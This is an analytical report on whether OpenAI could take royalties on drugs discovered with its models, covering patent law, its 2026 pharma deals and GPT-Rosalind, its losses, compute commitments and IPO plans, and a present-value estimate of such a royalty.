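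A royalty can also disappear if the drug company goes bankrupt. Mallinckrodt marketed Acthar Gel, a hormone treatment that its previous owner had sold outright for $100,000 and 1% of annual sales above $10 million. After Mallinckrodt filed for bankruptcy, the courts let it keep selling the drug without paying the royalty. Covington's *Financing Life Sciences* (2026) describes the royalty obligation in the appeal court's ruling as "not tied to" an intellectual property license. *Unsecured Synthetic Royalties May Be Returning* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that a 2022 decision in the Mallinckrodt bankruptcy froze the market for unsecured royalties for several years, though some investors have recently accepted them again.

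OpenAI would face the same risk, because it would have no patent on the drug to license. It could ask for a claim on the drug's future patents, as most investors do. But small biotechnology companies are the most likely to need OpenAI's computing and among the most likely to run out of money. Their later investors would also want those patents as security.

### Who owns what the AI suggests

OpenAI's standard terms for businesses give it no share of a customer's discovery. The customer owns what the model produces in response to its requests, and OpenAI transfers to the customer any rights it might have in that output. The terms don't make the output exclusive, and OpenAI warns that other customers may receive something similar. Two drug companies that ask about the same target could therefore get the same suggested molecule.

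Patent law wouldn't give OpenAI a share of a drug just because its model generated the idea. In the United States, a patent initially belongs to the inventors, who usually transfer it to their employer. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit ruled that only a human being can be an inventor. Stephen Thaler had applied for patents that named his AI system as the sole inventor, and the court upheld the Patent Office's refusal. In November 2025 the office told its examiners to treat AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or software, so supplying the model would not by itself make OpenAI an inventor.

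If OpenAI's scientists worked on a molecule jointly with a drug company, those who contributed significantly to the invention could become co-inventors, and OpenAI could end up owning part of the patent. OpenAI's position would then be much closer to Recursion's than to that of a company selling access through an API. US law lets each co-owner use a patent without the others' permission unless they have agreed otherwise, so the drug company would want to settle ownership before the work began.

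OpenAI could collect a royalty from a customer that simply uses its models only if the customer had agreed by contract to pay it. OpenAI could try to put that promise in its standard terms, but that would reverse Altman's assurance to API customers, and they could move to a competitor. A separately negotiated agreement, which Weil described in January, is much more plausible.

Such a contract would bind only the companies that signed it. If a small biotechnology company promised OpenAI 2% of sales and then sold the molecule to Takeda, Takeda would owe OpenAI nothing unless it had agreed to pay the royalty. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to require its partner to impose the royalty on any buyer. The owner of a patent on the drug itself doesn't have this problem, because it can sue anyone who sells the drug without permission.

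The rule on inventors also gives the two companies conflicting incentives when they record who designed a molecule. If the royalty depended on whether the model had proposed the molecule, OpenAI would want records showing that it had, while the drug company would want records showing that its chemists had conceived the invention, because a patent without a human inventor is invalid. The patent is probably safe if a chemist redesigned the model's suggestion, but it may not be if the chemist only typed in the name of a target and filed for a patent on the first molecule the model returned. A competitor that wanted to sell a cheap copy could use OpenAI's royalty records to attack the patent, and if it won, both OpenAI and the drug company would lose income.

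The companies could avoid this by tying the royalty to a named research program that OpenAI had helped to fund, regardless of who proposed the molecule. The trial court accepted Dyax's royalty as payment for research and shared risk, which gives this approach some support. The approach would also suit Altman's offer better than Friar's, because OpenAI could show that it had paid for computing instead of having to show that its model had made the discovery.

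## What OpenAI has agreed with drug companies since February 2026

OpenAI has not announced a royalty agreement with any drug company. As of early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also appear to have no public contracts that let a customer use their general models in exchange for a royalty, shares in the customer or milestone payments, though private ones could exist. OpenAI has kept selling to drug companies in the ten months since Altman's proposal, and how it sells to them is some evidence of what they will accept. The table also includes agreements from 2024 to show what OpenAI was already doing for drug companies when Altman made the proposal.

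| Dealing | What it covers | What is public about payment |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna, 2024 | ChatGPT for the company's staff | No terms |
| Sanofi and Formation Bio, 2024 | Custom AI software for drug development | No terms |
| Eli Lilly, 2024 | A search for drugs against resistant bacteria | No terms |
| Novo Nordisk, April 2026 | AI across the company, from discovery to sales, and staff training | No terms |
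| Rosalind, April 2026 | A model and tools for life-science research | Published prices since 5 October |
| Orchestra Bio, October 2026 | OpenAI's purchase of a company that makes software for managing drug development | Purchase price undisclosed |

### Agreements from before the proposal

Altman said in February that OpenAI had no royalty partnerships, Bloomberg Law reported. The terms of the 2024 agreements are secret, but his statement implies that none of them included a royalty at that point.

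The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* describes the agreements with Moderna, Sanofi and Formation Bio as ways to speed up drug development. Formation Bio is an unusual partner because it acquires drugs that other companies discovered and runs the trials itself, using AI to save time and money. If the software works, Formation Bio profits from drugs it owns, so it doesn't need to persuade another company to share its sales.

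Lilly's agreement was more directly about discovery. According to Fierce Biotech's *OpenAI launches biotech-specific AI model dubbed GPT-Rosalind*, the two companies set out to find new medicines for drug-resistant bacteria. New antibiotics usually sell too little for a royalty to be worth much, even though a discovery agreement seems a natural place for one.

### Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy, is the largest drug company known to have signed a new partnership with OpenAI since February. Novo Nordisk (2026) announced on 14 April that it would use OpenAI's models to analyze complex datasets and identify promising drug candidates. Much of the agreement covers work outside drug discovery, including manufacturing, distribution and corporate operations, and OpenAI will help train Novo's workforce of about 68,800 people. Novo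 planned to start with pilot programs and finish integrating the technology by the end of 2026. The pilots were under way by June, according to Digital Health Insights' *Novo Nordisk's OpenAI deal reaches far beyond drug discovery* (2026).

Novo did not disclose the financial terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs* (2026). The Daily Upside asked both companies whether the deal followed the model Friar had described on the podcast, and neither replied.

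The essay *Ozempic's Maker Just Bet Its Future on OpenAI* (2026) calls the missing terms "a telling omission" and says they suggest that OpenAI is getting equity, a share of revenue or milestone payments. It gives no other evidence. Companies routinely keep the price of software secret, so the terms would probably be undisclosed even if Novo were paying an ordinary fee.

A deal whose terms are secret may even be slightly less likely to include a royalty, because companies often publicize deals that include one. For example, the biotechnology news outlet GEN reports that Novo agreed to pay Valo Health, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, $190 million upfront and up to $4.6 billion in milestones, plus research funding and potential royalties. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 out of 100 AI partnerships include a royalty, and that companies keep the terms secret in half of those 10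 and in 90% of the other 90. Then 86 partnerships would have secret terms, and 5 of those would include a royalty. Learning that a partnership's terms were secret would lower the chance that it included a royalty from 10% to about 6%.

The scope of the deal also makes a royalty less likely, because a share of drug sales would be a strange way to pay for staff training or better-run factories. The companies could have combined a fee for that work with a royalty on newly discovered drugs, and nothing public rules this out. But Altman's offer was for research that a customer couldn't afford alone, and Novo had revenue of 309 billion Danish kroner in 2025, well over $40 billion. It expected sales and profit to fall by 5% to 13% this year, which might make it more eager to postpone costs, but it could still easily pay for its AI.

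According to *Ozempic's Maker Just Bet Its Future on OpenAI*, Novo already uses Anthropic's Claude in a research tool that looks for overlooked patterns in decades of trial results. It also has a research agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia. If OpenAI had insisted on a royalty, Novo could have kept OpenAI's models for office work and given the discovery work to another supplier.

### Rosalind

Two days after the Novo announcement, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. Of all its products, this one would have given OpenAI the best justification for asking for a share of customers' drugs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says the model can help scientists review evidence, form hypotheses and plan experiments. Its early customers include Moderna, the drug maker Amgen and Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells laboratory equipment.

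OpenAI gives access to Rosalind only to organizations it has vetted, because someone could misuse the model to do biological harm. It therefore knows who its customers are and could have negotiated a separate royalty with each, but it chose published prices instead. The Decoder reported that using Rosalind during the initial preview did not draw on a customer's existing credits or tokens. In September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide and said published pricing would begin on 5 October.

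OpenAI can still negotiate a different price with a large customer after publishing one. But it also promised that all eligible organizations would keep getting the latest Rosalind models as it released them. This removes one reason a drug company might have given up part of its sales, which was to use the best model before its competitors could. Novo would have more reason to pay a royalty if Lilly had to wait a year for the same model.

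OpenAI's tests show that Rosalind is useful, but perhaps not hard for customers to replace. On LABBench2, which tests research tasks such as searching the literature and designing laboratory protocols, it beat OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.4, on 6 of 11 tasks. On the other five, a customer could apparently have done as well with GPT-5.4.

A more impressive result came from a test with Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies. The model had to predict the behavior of unpublished RNA sequences, which could not have been in its training data, and then generate new ones. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts by the model ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on generation.

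Taking the best of ten attempts makes a high score much more likely. If ten scores were picked at random from a large group of experts, at least one would be in the top 5% about 40% of the time. A drug company also can't know which of ten suggestions is best until it has paid to test them all. The result still suggests that the model is good at this kind of task, but it is weak evidence of how many approved drugs the model would produce. heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that OpenAI advises researchers to treat the model's results as preliminary and check them independently.

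OpenAI has since given GPT‑Rosalind the coding and tool-using abilities of GPT-5.5, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. Rosalind is now the name of a product line, and OpenAI's *Rosalind* describes one part of it, a workspace where scientists can use the model alongside their other research tools. Software companies usually expand this way, by selling more features to the same users.

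Many university laboratories couldn't pay for much of this. On 15 October, OpenAI introduced a plan that gives eligible academic laboratories what OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* calls "sponsored access". The plan resembles Altman's idea in that OpenAI helps with the cost of AI for researchers who lack money. But OpenAI announced it as sponsorship and didn't suggest that it was investing in the laboratories' discoveries. Asking for a royalty would also have caused problems for laboratories funded by NIH, which discourages them from agreeing to one.

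### Orchestra Bio

OpenAI moved into the later stages of drug development on 20 October, when it bought Orchestra Bio. OpenAI says drug companies often coordinate their many departments and outside contractors with systems that don't connect to one another. Mills reports that Orchestra's customers can use AI agents to monitor studies, track a program's schedule and spot possible delays. OpenAI is combining Orchestra's staff and technology with Rosalind.

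Albergotti saw clinical trials as the main obstacle in medicine. OpenAI can now sell help with running them, but that help is still a poor basis for a royalty.

Saving time in trials can add so much to a drug's sales that OpenAI might prefer a share of that gain to a monthly subscription, but it would have to prove that its software had saved the time. A bonus for finishing recruitment by an agreed date would be simpler, and OpenAI could collect it within a year or two. But the trial's doctors and managers would also have helped meet the date, and the drug company would have a reason to push for a deadline that OpenAI was likely to miss.

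### What other AI companies offer

Anthropic has taken similar steps. It offers Claude for Life Sciences, which heise considers comparable to Rosalind. In April it bought the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million, and in June it launched Claude Science, a research platform that connects scientific databases, analysis tools and specialized agents. According to Mills, it announced its own biological research lab in September. An AI company with a lab could patent its own discoveries and sell or license them, without asking customers for a share of what they discover.

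Anthropic recently went public, and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presents drug discovery as part of its plan to keep growing and become profitable. The prospectus for its share sale says AI could greatly speed up progress in biology and medicine, but that statement leaves open whether Anthropic would make money from this through subscriptions, usage charges or drugs of its own.

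Drug companies have several alternatives to OpenAI. pharmaphorum's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind, its drug discovery AI* notes that Amazon had launched a drug discovery platform days before Rosalind, and that it competes with systems from Nvidia, Anthropic and Alphabet. Alphabet's drug royalties would come through Isomorphic, not through Google's general models.

Even sellers of specialized models may accept a fee. According to *Ozempic's Maker Just Bet Its Future on OpenAI*, Lilly pays a "mid-eight-figure annual access fee" (roughly $50 million), apparently to Chai Discovery, whose models help design drugs. To earn as much from a 1% royalty, a supplier would need its customer to sell $5 billion of AI-discovered drugs a year. If OpenAI could charge fees of that size, it would need royalties much less.

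### Software supplier or investor in drugs

So far, OpenAI appears to be acting as a software supplier. It sells Rosalind at published prices, trains Novo's staff, and bought Orchestra for its software and team. It also uses consulting firms, including McKinsey and Bain, to help customers fit Rosalind into their work, as business software companies often do. A supplier wants as many drug companies as possible to use its product and has little reason to care which of them finds the next important drug.

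Ten months may be too short to judge whether OpenAI will invest in drugs. To do so, it would first need a model that drug companies trusted, then a way to tell good drug programs from bad ones, and it has been acquiring both. Rosalind could help it judge a proposed target, and Orchestra's software could show whether a partner's trial was running late. OpenAI could also make a small investment in a private biotechnology company without announcing it.

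This explanation is possible, but it depends on what OpenAI might do later, while the supplier explanation fits what it has already done. OpenAI would also face a conflict of interest. Novo and Lilly both have agreements with OpenAI, and they compete fiercely in obesity drugs. If OpenAI held a royalty on a new Novo obesity drug, Lilly might hesitate to put its obesity research into OpenAI's models, even under strict confidentiality rules. OpenAI could lose more in fees from Lilly than it gained from Novo's drug. It could reduce the problem by investing only in diseases that its large customers ignore, but those drugs would probably sell less.

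No contract has appeared that names a research program, commits OpenAI to pay for computing and gives it a royalty or shares in return. Such a contract would be the clearest sign of a change. Another sign would be a group of OpenAI chemists choosing which molecules to develop, and that has not appeared either.

Some people at OpenAI seem to think there is more money in owning drugs. In July, the researcher Miles Wang was leaving to start a drug discovery company, and several colleagues planned to join him. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Wang was in talks to raise about $200 million at a $2 billion valuation. Wang disputed both the figures and the description of the company, so neither is certain.

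According to TechCrunch's sources, the company might look for new uses for approved drugs and for candidates that failed in earlier trials. An approved drug has already passed safety tests, so this would avoid some of the long wait that makes a royalty on a new molecule unattractive, though the drug would still need a trial to show that it worked for the new disease. Wang's plan, like Weil's departure to found Warp Sciences, suggests that some people who know OpenAI's models best would rather use them in their own companies than collect a percentage from someone else's. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's own prospects, since a founder can own a large part of a startup and an OpenAI employee cannot expect a similar share of any royalty.

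The OpenAI Foundation separately makes charitable grants. It launched a program on Alzheimer's disease in April and added the grants for public health data in September. Mahajan and Trefethen describe one of the September grants, to the University of North Carolina, which will study hundreds of tumors to help researchers design personalized cancer vaccines. The university will measure which targets appear on the tumor cells' surface and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them, then publish the data without patients' identities. Anyone may use the results to develop a vaccine, including companies that have never bought anything from OpenAI.

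## What OpenAI spends on computing and what it earns

On the OpenAI Podcast, Friar named a share of drug sales as one way OpenAI could keep paying for compute. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion.

### Losses and cash burn

The figures in the table come from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified.

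| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Cost of revenue, much of it for running the models for users | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.8 billion | $20.9 billion |

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue exceeded the cost of serving its users by about $5.6 billion, but it spent more than three times that on research. Without any research spending, it would still have lost about $1.7 billion, mainly because of sales and marketing. Rolfes (2026), in PitchBook's *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion*, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for the computing that trained and ran its models at $17.2 billion, about half of its total spending. OpenAI's net loss was about $39 billion, much larger than these figures imply, mostly because of a one-time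 accounting charge connected with its change into a for-profit company.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $6.7 billion in the second, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). The adjusted figure leaves out the shares OpenAI gives employees as pay, which were worth $2.6 billion for the quarter (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). Including them brings the loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

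Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash payments exceed its cash receipts. It can be smaller than the operating loss, because paying employees in shares uses no cash, or larger, because a company may pay for equipment or computing before using it. OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025, when its operating loss was $20.9 billion. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

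OpenAI is expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion it forecast in February, when Altman proposed the royalty (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*). 杨 attributes the increase mainly to large computing contracts and to hardware, since OpenAI is developing its own chip and a consumer device. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves about $41 billion for the other nine months. It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027.

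### Quarterly and annualized revenue

OpenAI told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, but its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is only $40 billion. Both figures can be correct because annualized revenue is based on the most recent sales, and sales rose during the quarter. For example, if OpenAI took in $2.6 billion in July, $3.2 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September, its revenue for the quarter would be $10 billion, but September's revenue multiplied by twelve would be just over $50 billion.

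The quarterly figure is money OpenAI has already earned, while the annualized figure is a forecast that assumes customers will keep spending as they did recently. Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. The projection can be badly wrong for customers with irregular needs. If a drug company spent $2 million on a one-month search for a molecule and OpenAI projected that month forward, the search would add $24 million to annualized revenue. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the annualized figure, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

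Forlini, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below what the company had expected. That implies a target of about $62 billion. 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026) describes the target as one for the whole quarter, so OpenAI still had December to reach it, but annualized revenue would have needed to grow by about 25% that month.

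Two flat months don't threaten this year's revenue forecast of $35 billion. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, close to the nearly $13 billion that 杨 says it expects. The forecast for 2027 is much harder to meet. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. If OpenAI starts the year at $50 billion annualized, it will need steady growth of about 12% a month, which would bring it to around $190 billion annualized by the end of the year.

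### How firm the computing commitments are

OpenAI and the people who have seen its plans have given several totals for its spending on computing.

| Total | Period | When it appeared | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1.4 trillion | "The coming years", with no end date | Autumn 2025 | Commitments to AI infrastructure |
| About $600 billion | Through 2030 | February 2026 | Planned spending on compute |
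| About $750 billion | Through 2030 | July 2026 | Planned spending on compute |
| About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | A July 2026 presentation, which the Financial Times reported in September | Compute and infrastructure |

OpenAI itself gave the $1.4 trillion figure. The $600 billion figure comes from an anonymous source who told Fortune (2026) what OpenAI had said to investors. The two totals cover different periods, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI cut its planned spending by more than half. A contract that runs past 2030 would count in full toward the $1.4 trillion but only in part toward the $600 billion. OpenAI may also have reduced its plans, since it presented the lower number as a more moderate target.

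OpenAI has reportedly raised its February target of $600 billion for computing. In July, Hess (2026) reported an increase to $750 billion in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cites a higher figure but warns that it may include kinds of infrastructure that the February target left out. Even the $600 billion plan averages $120 billion a year over five years, more than three times the revenue OpenAI expects in 2026.

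OpenAI has signed contracts for some of this computing, but signing a contract doesn't always fix when or how much it will pay. 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*, list three of the largest:

- Oracle will provide 6 gigawatts of data centers, most of them still in development. A gigawatt measures the electricity a data center can draw, and AI companies use it as a rough measure of computing capacity.
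- Amazon will provide $138 billion of cloud computing over eight years.
- Microsoft will provide another $250 billion, with no published timetable.

A newer agreement in Ohio is even less definite, covering "up to" roughly 8 gigawatts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). The first 0.8 gigawatts should be running by 2028, and Nvidia will back that phase with as much as $105 billion.

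Friar wrote in January that OpenAI builds flexibility into its contracts and commits capital in stages, as customer demand appears. That suggests it could delay or drop some later stages. But some computing contracts require the buyer to pay for capacity it doesn't use, and OpenAI hasn't published how much of its total falls under such contracts. Rolfes expects that OpenAI would have to be more precise in a prospectus for a share sale. Until then, the $600 billion and the later totals are best read as plans that include some firm obligations.

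Outside money also makes the plans look cheaper than they are. Between May and July, OpenAI cut its forecast of total cash burn for 2026 through 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even though its computing plans had grown. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction. They will presumably want OpenAI to pay for the finished data centers, so part of the cost is only delayed.

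### Whether more compute brings more revenue

Friar's January post also gives OpenAI's justification for buying so much computing power. She wrote that the company's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute", and gave three years of figures for both. The last column below divides one by the other.

| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Annualized revenue per gigawatt |
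|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | More than $20 billion | More than $10 billion |

The ratio between OpenAI's computing and its revenue is very steady, but it can't show which caused the other to grow. A company whose sales triple will probably buy about three times as much computing to serve its customers, and will find it easier to raise the money. Friar made the stronger claim that OpenAI would have grown faster in those years with more computing. That is plausible, because OpenAI was delaying products for lack of capacity.

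Her claim fits the autumn of 2026 less well. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that people familiar with the company told The Wall Street Journal that neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped. They were describing weak demand, which more data centers wouldn't fix. They blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model came out in mid-November and revenue had been flat since the end of September.

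Lower prices may also have reduced OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt of computing. The company cut the price of its latest models this year to win business customers. If customers use 25% more AI at prices 20% lower, OpenAI's revenue stays the same, but it needs more computing to serve them. Revenue per gigawatt then falls even if all the computing is in use.

Two months is too short to overturn a three-year pattern, and Friar had already written that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage. OpenAI also hasn't said how much compute it added in the autumn. 鲍 and 张 report that it considered itself very short of compute as recently as September. If weak demand has since left some of its capacity idle, Altman's royalty offer would cost OpenAI less, because it could lend a drug company computing that no one else was paying for.

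### Subscriptions, business sales and advertising

ChatGPT has nearly 100 million paying users, according to 金融界. They make up 8.5% of the people who use it each week, so OpenAI has to find another way to earn money from the rest.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in early November that sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter and made up more than half of revenue. On annualized revenue of $50 billion, that would be more than $25 billion. 金融界 attributes some of the growth to companies looking for a cheaper alternative to Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's business customers include drug companies such as Novo Nordisk, and sales to businesses have grown without any public sign of a royalty.

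Advertising revenue is much smaller but growing quickly. Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February, although Altman had once called advertising a "last resort". Annualized ad revenue reached $1 billion in August and, according to 박, has since reached $3 billion, about 6% of the total. OpenAI built its ad business to this size in ten months, less time than Insilico expects to need to recruit patients for its phase 3 trial. Because OpenAI's total revenue has barely changed since September, subscriptions and business sales together can't have grown much.

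OpenAI is also trying to sell more cybersecurity products through a program called Daybreak. It has called the commercial opportunity significant without giving a revenue figure.

### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI itself owes a share of its revenue to Microsoft, its early backer, and originally agreed to pay 20%. The Information reports that this could have cost OpenAI as much as $135 billion through 2030 if it met its long-term revenue goals, and that new terms will save it $97 billion. The remaining $38 billion matches the cap that Rolfes reports on Microsoft's share through 2030.

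In its original agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI was in the position that drug companies would be in under Altman's offer. Microsoft supplied money and computing before anyone knew how much OpenAI would sell, in return for a percentage of sales. The percentage became very expensive once OpenAI succeeded, so OpenAI negotiated a limit. A drug company with a successful product would have the same reason to renegotiate. It could also insist on a limit at the start, as most companies do when they sell a synthetic royalty.

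Microsoft's 20% share applied to all of OpenAI's revenue. Those payments could start early because OpenAI was already selling subscriptions, unlike royalties on a drug that nobody has discovered yet.

### Investors and the share listing

OpenAI's revenue from customers doesn't cover its costs, so it depends on investors. In February, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that it had raised $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Other investors brought the round to $122 billion, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing or chips to OpenAI, so some of their money will come back to them as payment.

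Raising money has since become harder. OpenAI is trying to raise another $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Forlini reports that it had already lowered both figures and was still struggling, and Dina reports that it has given investors more time to decide. The $20 billion would cover only about five months of cash burn at this year's average rate. OpenAI could borrow instead, but loans are expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

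A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for roughly three years at the rate it expects to burn cash in 2026 and 2027. But if the July forecast of $278 billion in cash burn through 2030 still holds, OpenAI will burn about $193 billion of that from 2028 to 2030. It will start 2028 with less than $90 billion of its current cash, so it will need to find more than $100 billion elsewhere.

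A stock market listing is the most obvious source of money, and OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June. Rolfes reports that Altman had been planning to list in September 2026, while Friar had preferred 2027 since the previous autumn, partly because of the size of the company's spending commitments. Friar told staff in August that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or earlier if it kept growing fast, and called the listing "another fundraise" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Two investors have since told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improves quickly.

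### Brockman's memo

On 3 December, Brockman sent staff a memo about preparing for the listing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's most important measure, ahead of weekly users. He objected that measures like weekly users "require a second step to turn into revenue".

Time-discounted revenue is the revenue OpenAI expects, reduced to account for the time it has to wait. Revenue of R that arrives in t years is worth R/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the yearly discount rate. The rate affects distant revenue far more than near-term revenue, as the table shows for an expected $100 million.

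| Discount rate | Arrives in six months | Arrives in twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | $95 million | $32 million |
| 20% a year | $91 million | $11 million |

Brockman's reported remarks don't include a rate, but he told staff that most projects should aim for something like six months because "two years is an eternity in AI". A royalty on an undiscovered drug would take much longer than six months to produce income.

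Yet he made an exception for long-term investments such as using AI to develop medicines, according to 凤凰网. That could mean taking royalties, but OpenAI could also improve Rosalind, which already brings in usage charges, or develop its own drugs. The exception suggests that its leaders still think medicine is worth investing in for the long term, even while they are under pressure to increase sales before the listing.

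Even without the wait for royalties, the new measure would be biased against them because it counts revenue rather than profit. When OpenAI sells $10 million of tokens, it has to pay for the computing that produces them, but it keeps nearly all of $10 million in royalties because it has already paid for the research. Brockman partly allowed for this by telling staff that using compute more efficiently would leave more of it to earn revenue.

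## What a drug royalty would be worth to OpenAI

OpenAI could value a drug royalty using Brockman's time-discounted revenue, as long as it also allowed for the chance that the drug fails. Drug companies already value their own projects this way. Svennebring and Wikberg (2013), in *Net present value approaches for drug discovery*, describe the usual method, which is to multiply each future payment by the probability of receiving it and then reduce it for the years of waiting. A royalty pays nothing before approval, so for OpenAI the calculation simplifies to:

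expected present value = probability of approval × royalty rate × sales discounted to today

Dividing each year's sales by (1 + r)^t, as for Brockman's measure, and adding the results gives the discounted total. OpenAI has published no royalty terms, so every input below is an assumption.

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Probability of approval | 10% |
| Royalty rate | 2% |
| Sales | $1 billion a year in years 11 to 20, and nothing before or after |
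| Discount rate | 10% a year |

At that discount rate, $1 billion of sales in year 11 is worth $350 million today, and the same sales in year 20 are worth $149 million. Sales from all ten years together are worth $2.37 billion. A 2% royalty on them is worth $47.4 million, and a 10% chance of getting it is worth about $4.7 million.

Royalties on about 9,500 drug programs like this one would together be worth $45 billion, the amount of cash OpenAI is expected to burn this year. OpenAI would not receive the first payment for more than ten years.

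### Whether the assumptions are reasonable

The usual rule of thumb is that a drug about to enter human trials has a 10% chance of being approved. Chancellor (2024) traces this to a 2014 paper that found a rate of 10.4%. Among more recent estimates, Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives 6.7% for 2014 to 2023. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found an average of 14.3% across 18 large companies, with rates ranging from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen.

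Part of the gap arises because Schuhmacher's team looked only at whether a drug won its first approval and ignored later attempts to win approval for other diseases. That is probably the better measure for OpenAI, since one approval is enough to start royalty payments and a royalty would normally cover all of a drug's sales.

AI may raise a drug's chance of approval. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, puts the phase 1 success rate of AI-enabled programs at small companies at 75%. Replacing the 47% in Norstella's figures with 75%, and leaving the later phases unchanged, raises the chance of approval from 6.7% to 10.6%, about what the base case assumes. Dimensions' *AI-discovered drugs and the future of pharma R&D* quotes an estimate by Jayatunga and colleagues that AI could raise the overall success rate to between 9% and 18%. At 18%,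 the royalty would be worth $8.5 million.

A ten-year wait also fits a drug about to enter trials, because the industry's median time for clinical development was 10 years in 2025. A program starting animal tests has similar prospects, according to *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). Its stage times add up to about 9.8 years, and it gives an 8.5% chance of approval, ranging from 4.1% for cancer drugs to 17.8% for blood disorders.

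But Altman was talking about starting before anyone has a molecule. Schuhmacher and colleagues put the average time from the first idea to a drug's launch at 14 years. If sales ran from year 15 to year 24, the royalty would be worth $3.2 million. The search might also find nothing. Svennebring and Wikberg treat it as a series of yearly attempts, and their rough figures suggest $3 million buys about a 20% chance each year of finding a molecule fit for human trials. If OpenAI's partner were willing to search for up to five years, it would have a 67% chance of finding one. Allowing for the risk and the extra waiting reduces the $4.7 million to about $2.5 million.

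The discount rate matters nearly as much. Sertkaya and colleagues used 11% a year after inflation and found estimates for the drug industry between 8.1% and 14.5%. The royalty is worth $6.1 million at 8.1% and $2.6 million at 14.5%. OpenAI might reasonably use a higher rate than a drug company, because it needs money soon and investors have been slow to provide it. At 20%, the royalty is worth $1.4 million.

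A 2% royalty is low compared with the 7% median in Covington's study of synthetic royalties, but the investors in those deals provided cash, while OpenAI would be offering a general tool that has close substitutes.

### Better odds, faster trials and bigger drugs

The table shows changes to the base case that favor OpenAI. The last column gives the average number of approved drugs the programs would produce.

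| Case | Value per program | Programs to equal $45 billion | Approved drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $4.7 million | 9,500 | 950 |
| Sales start five years sooner, in years 6 to 15 | $7.6 million | 5,900 | 590 |
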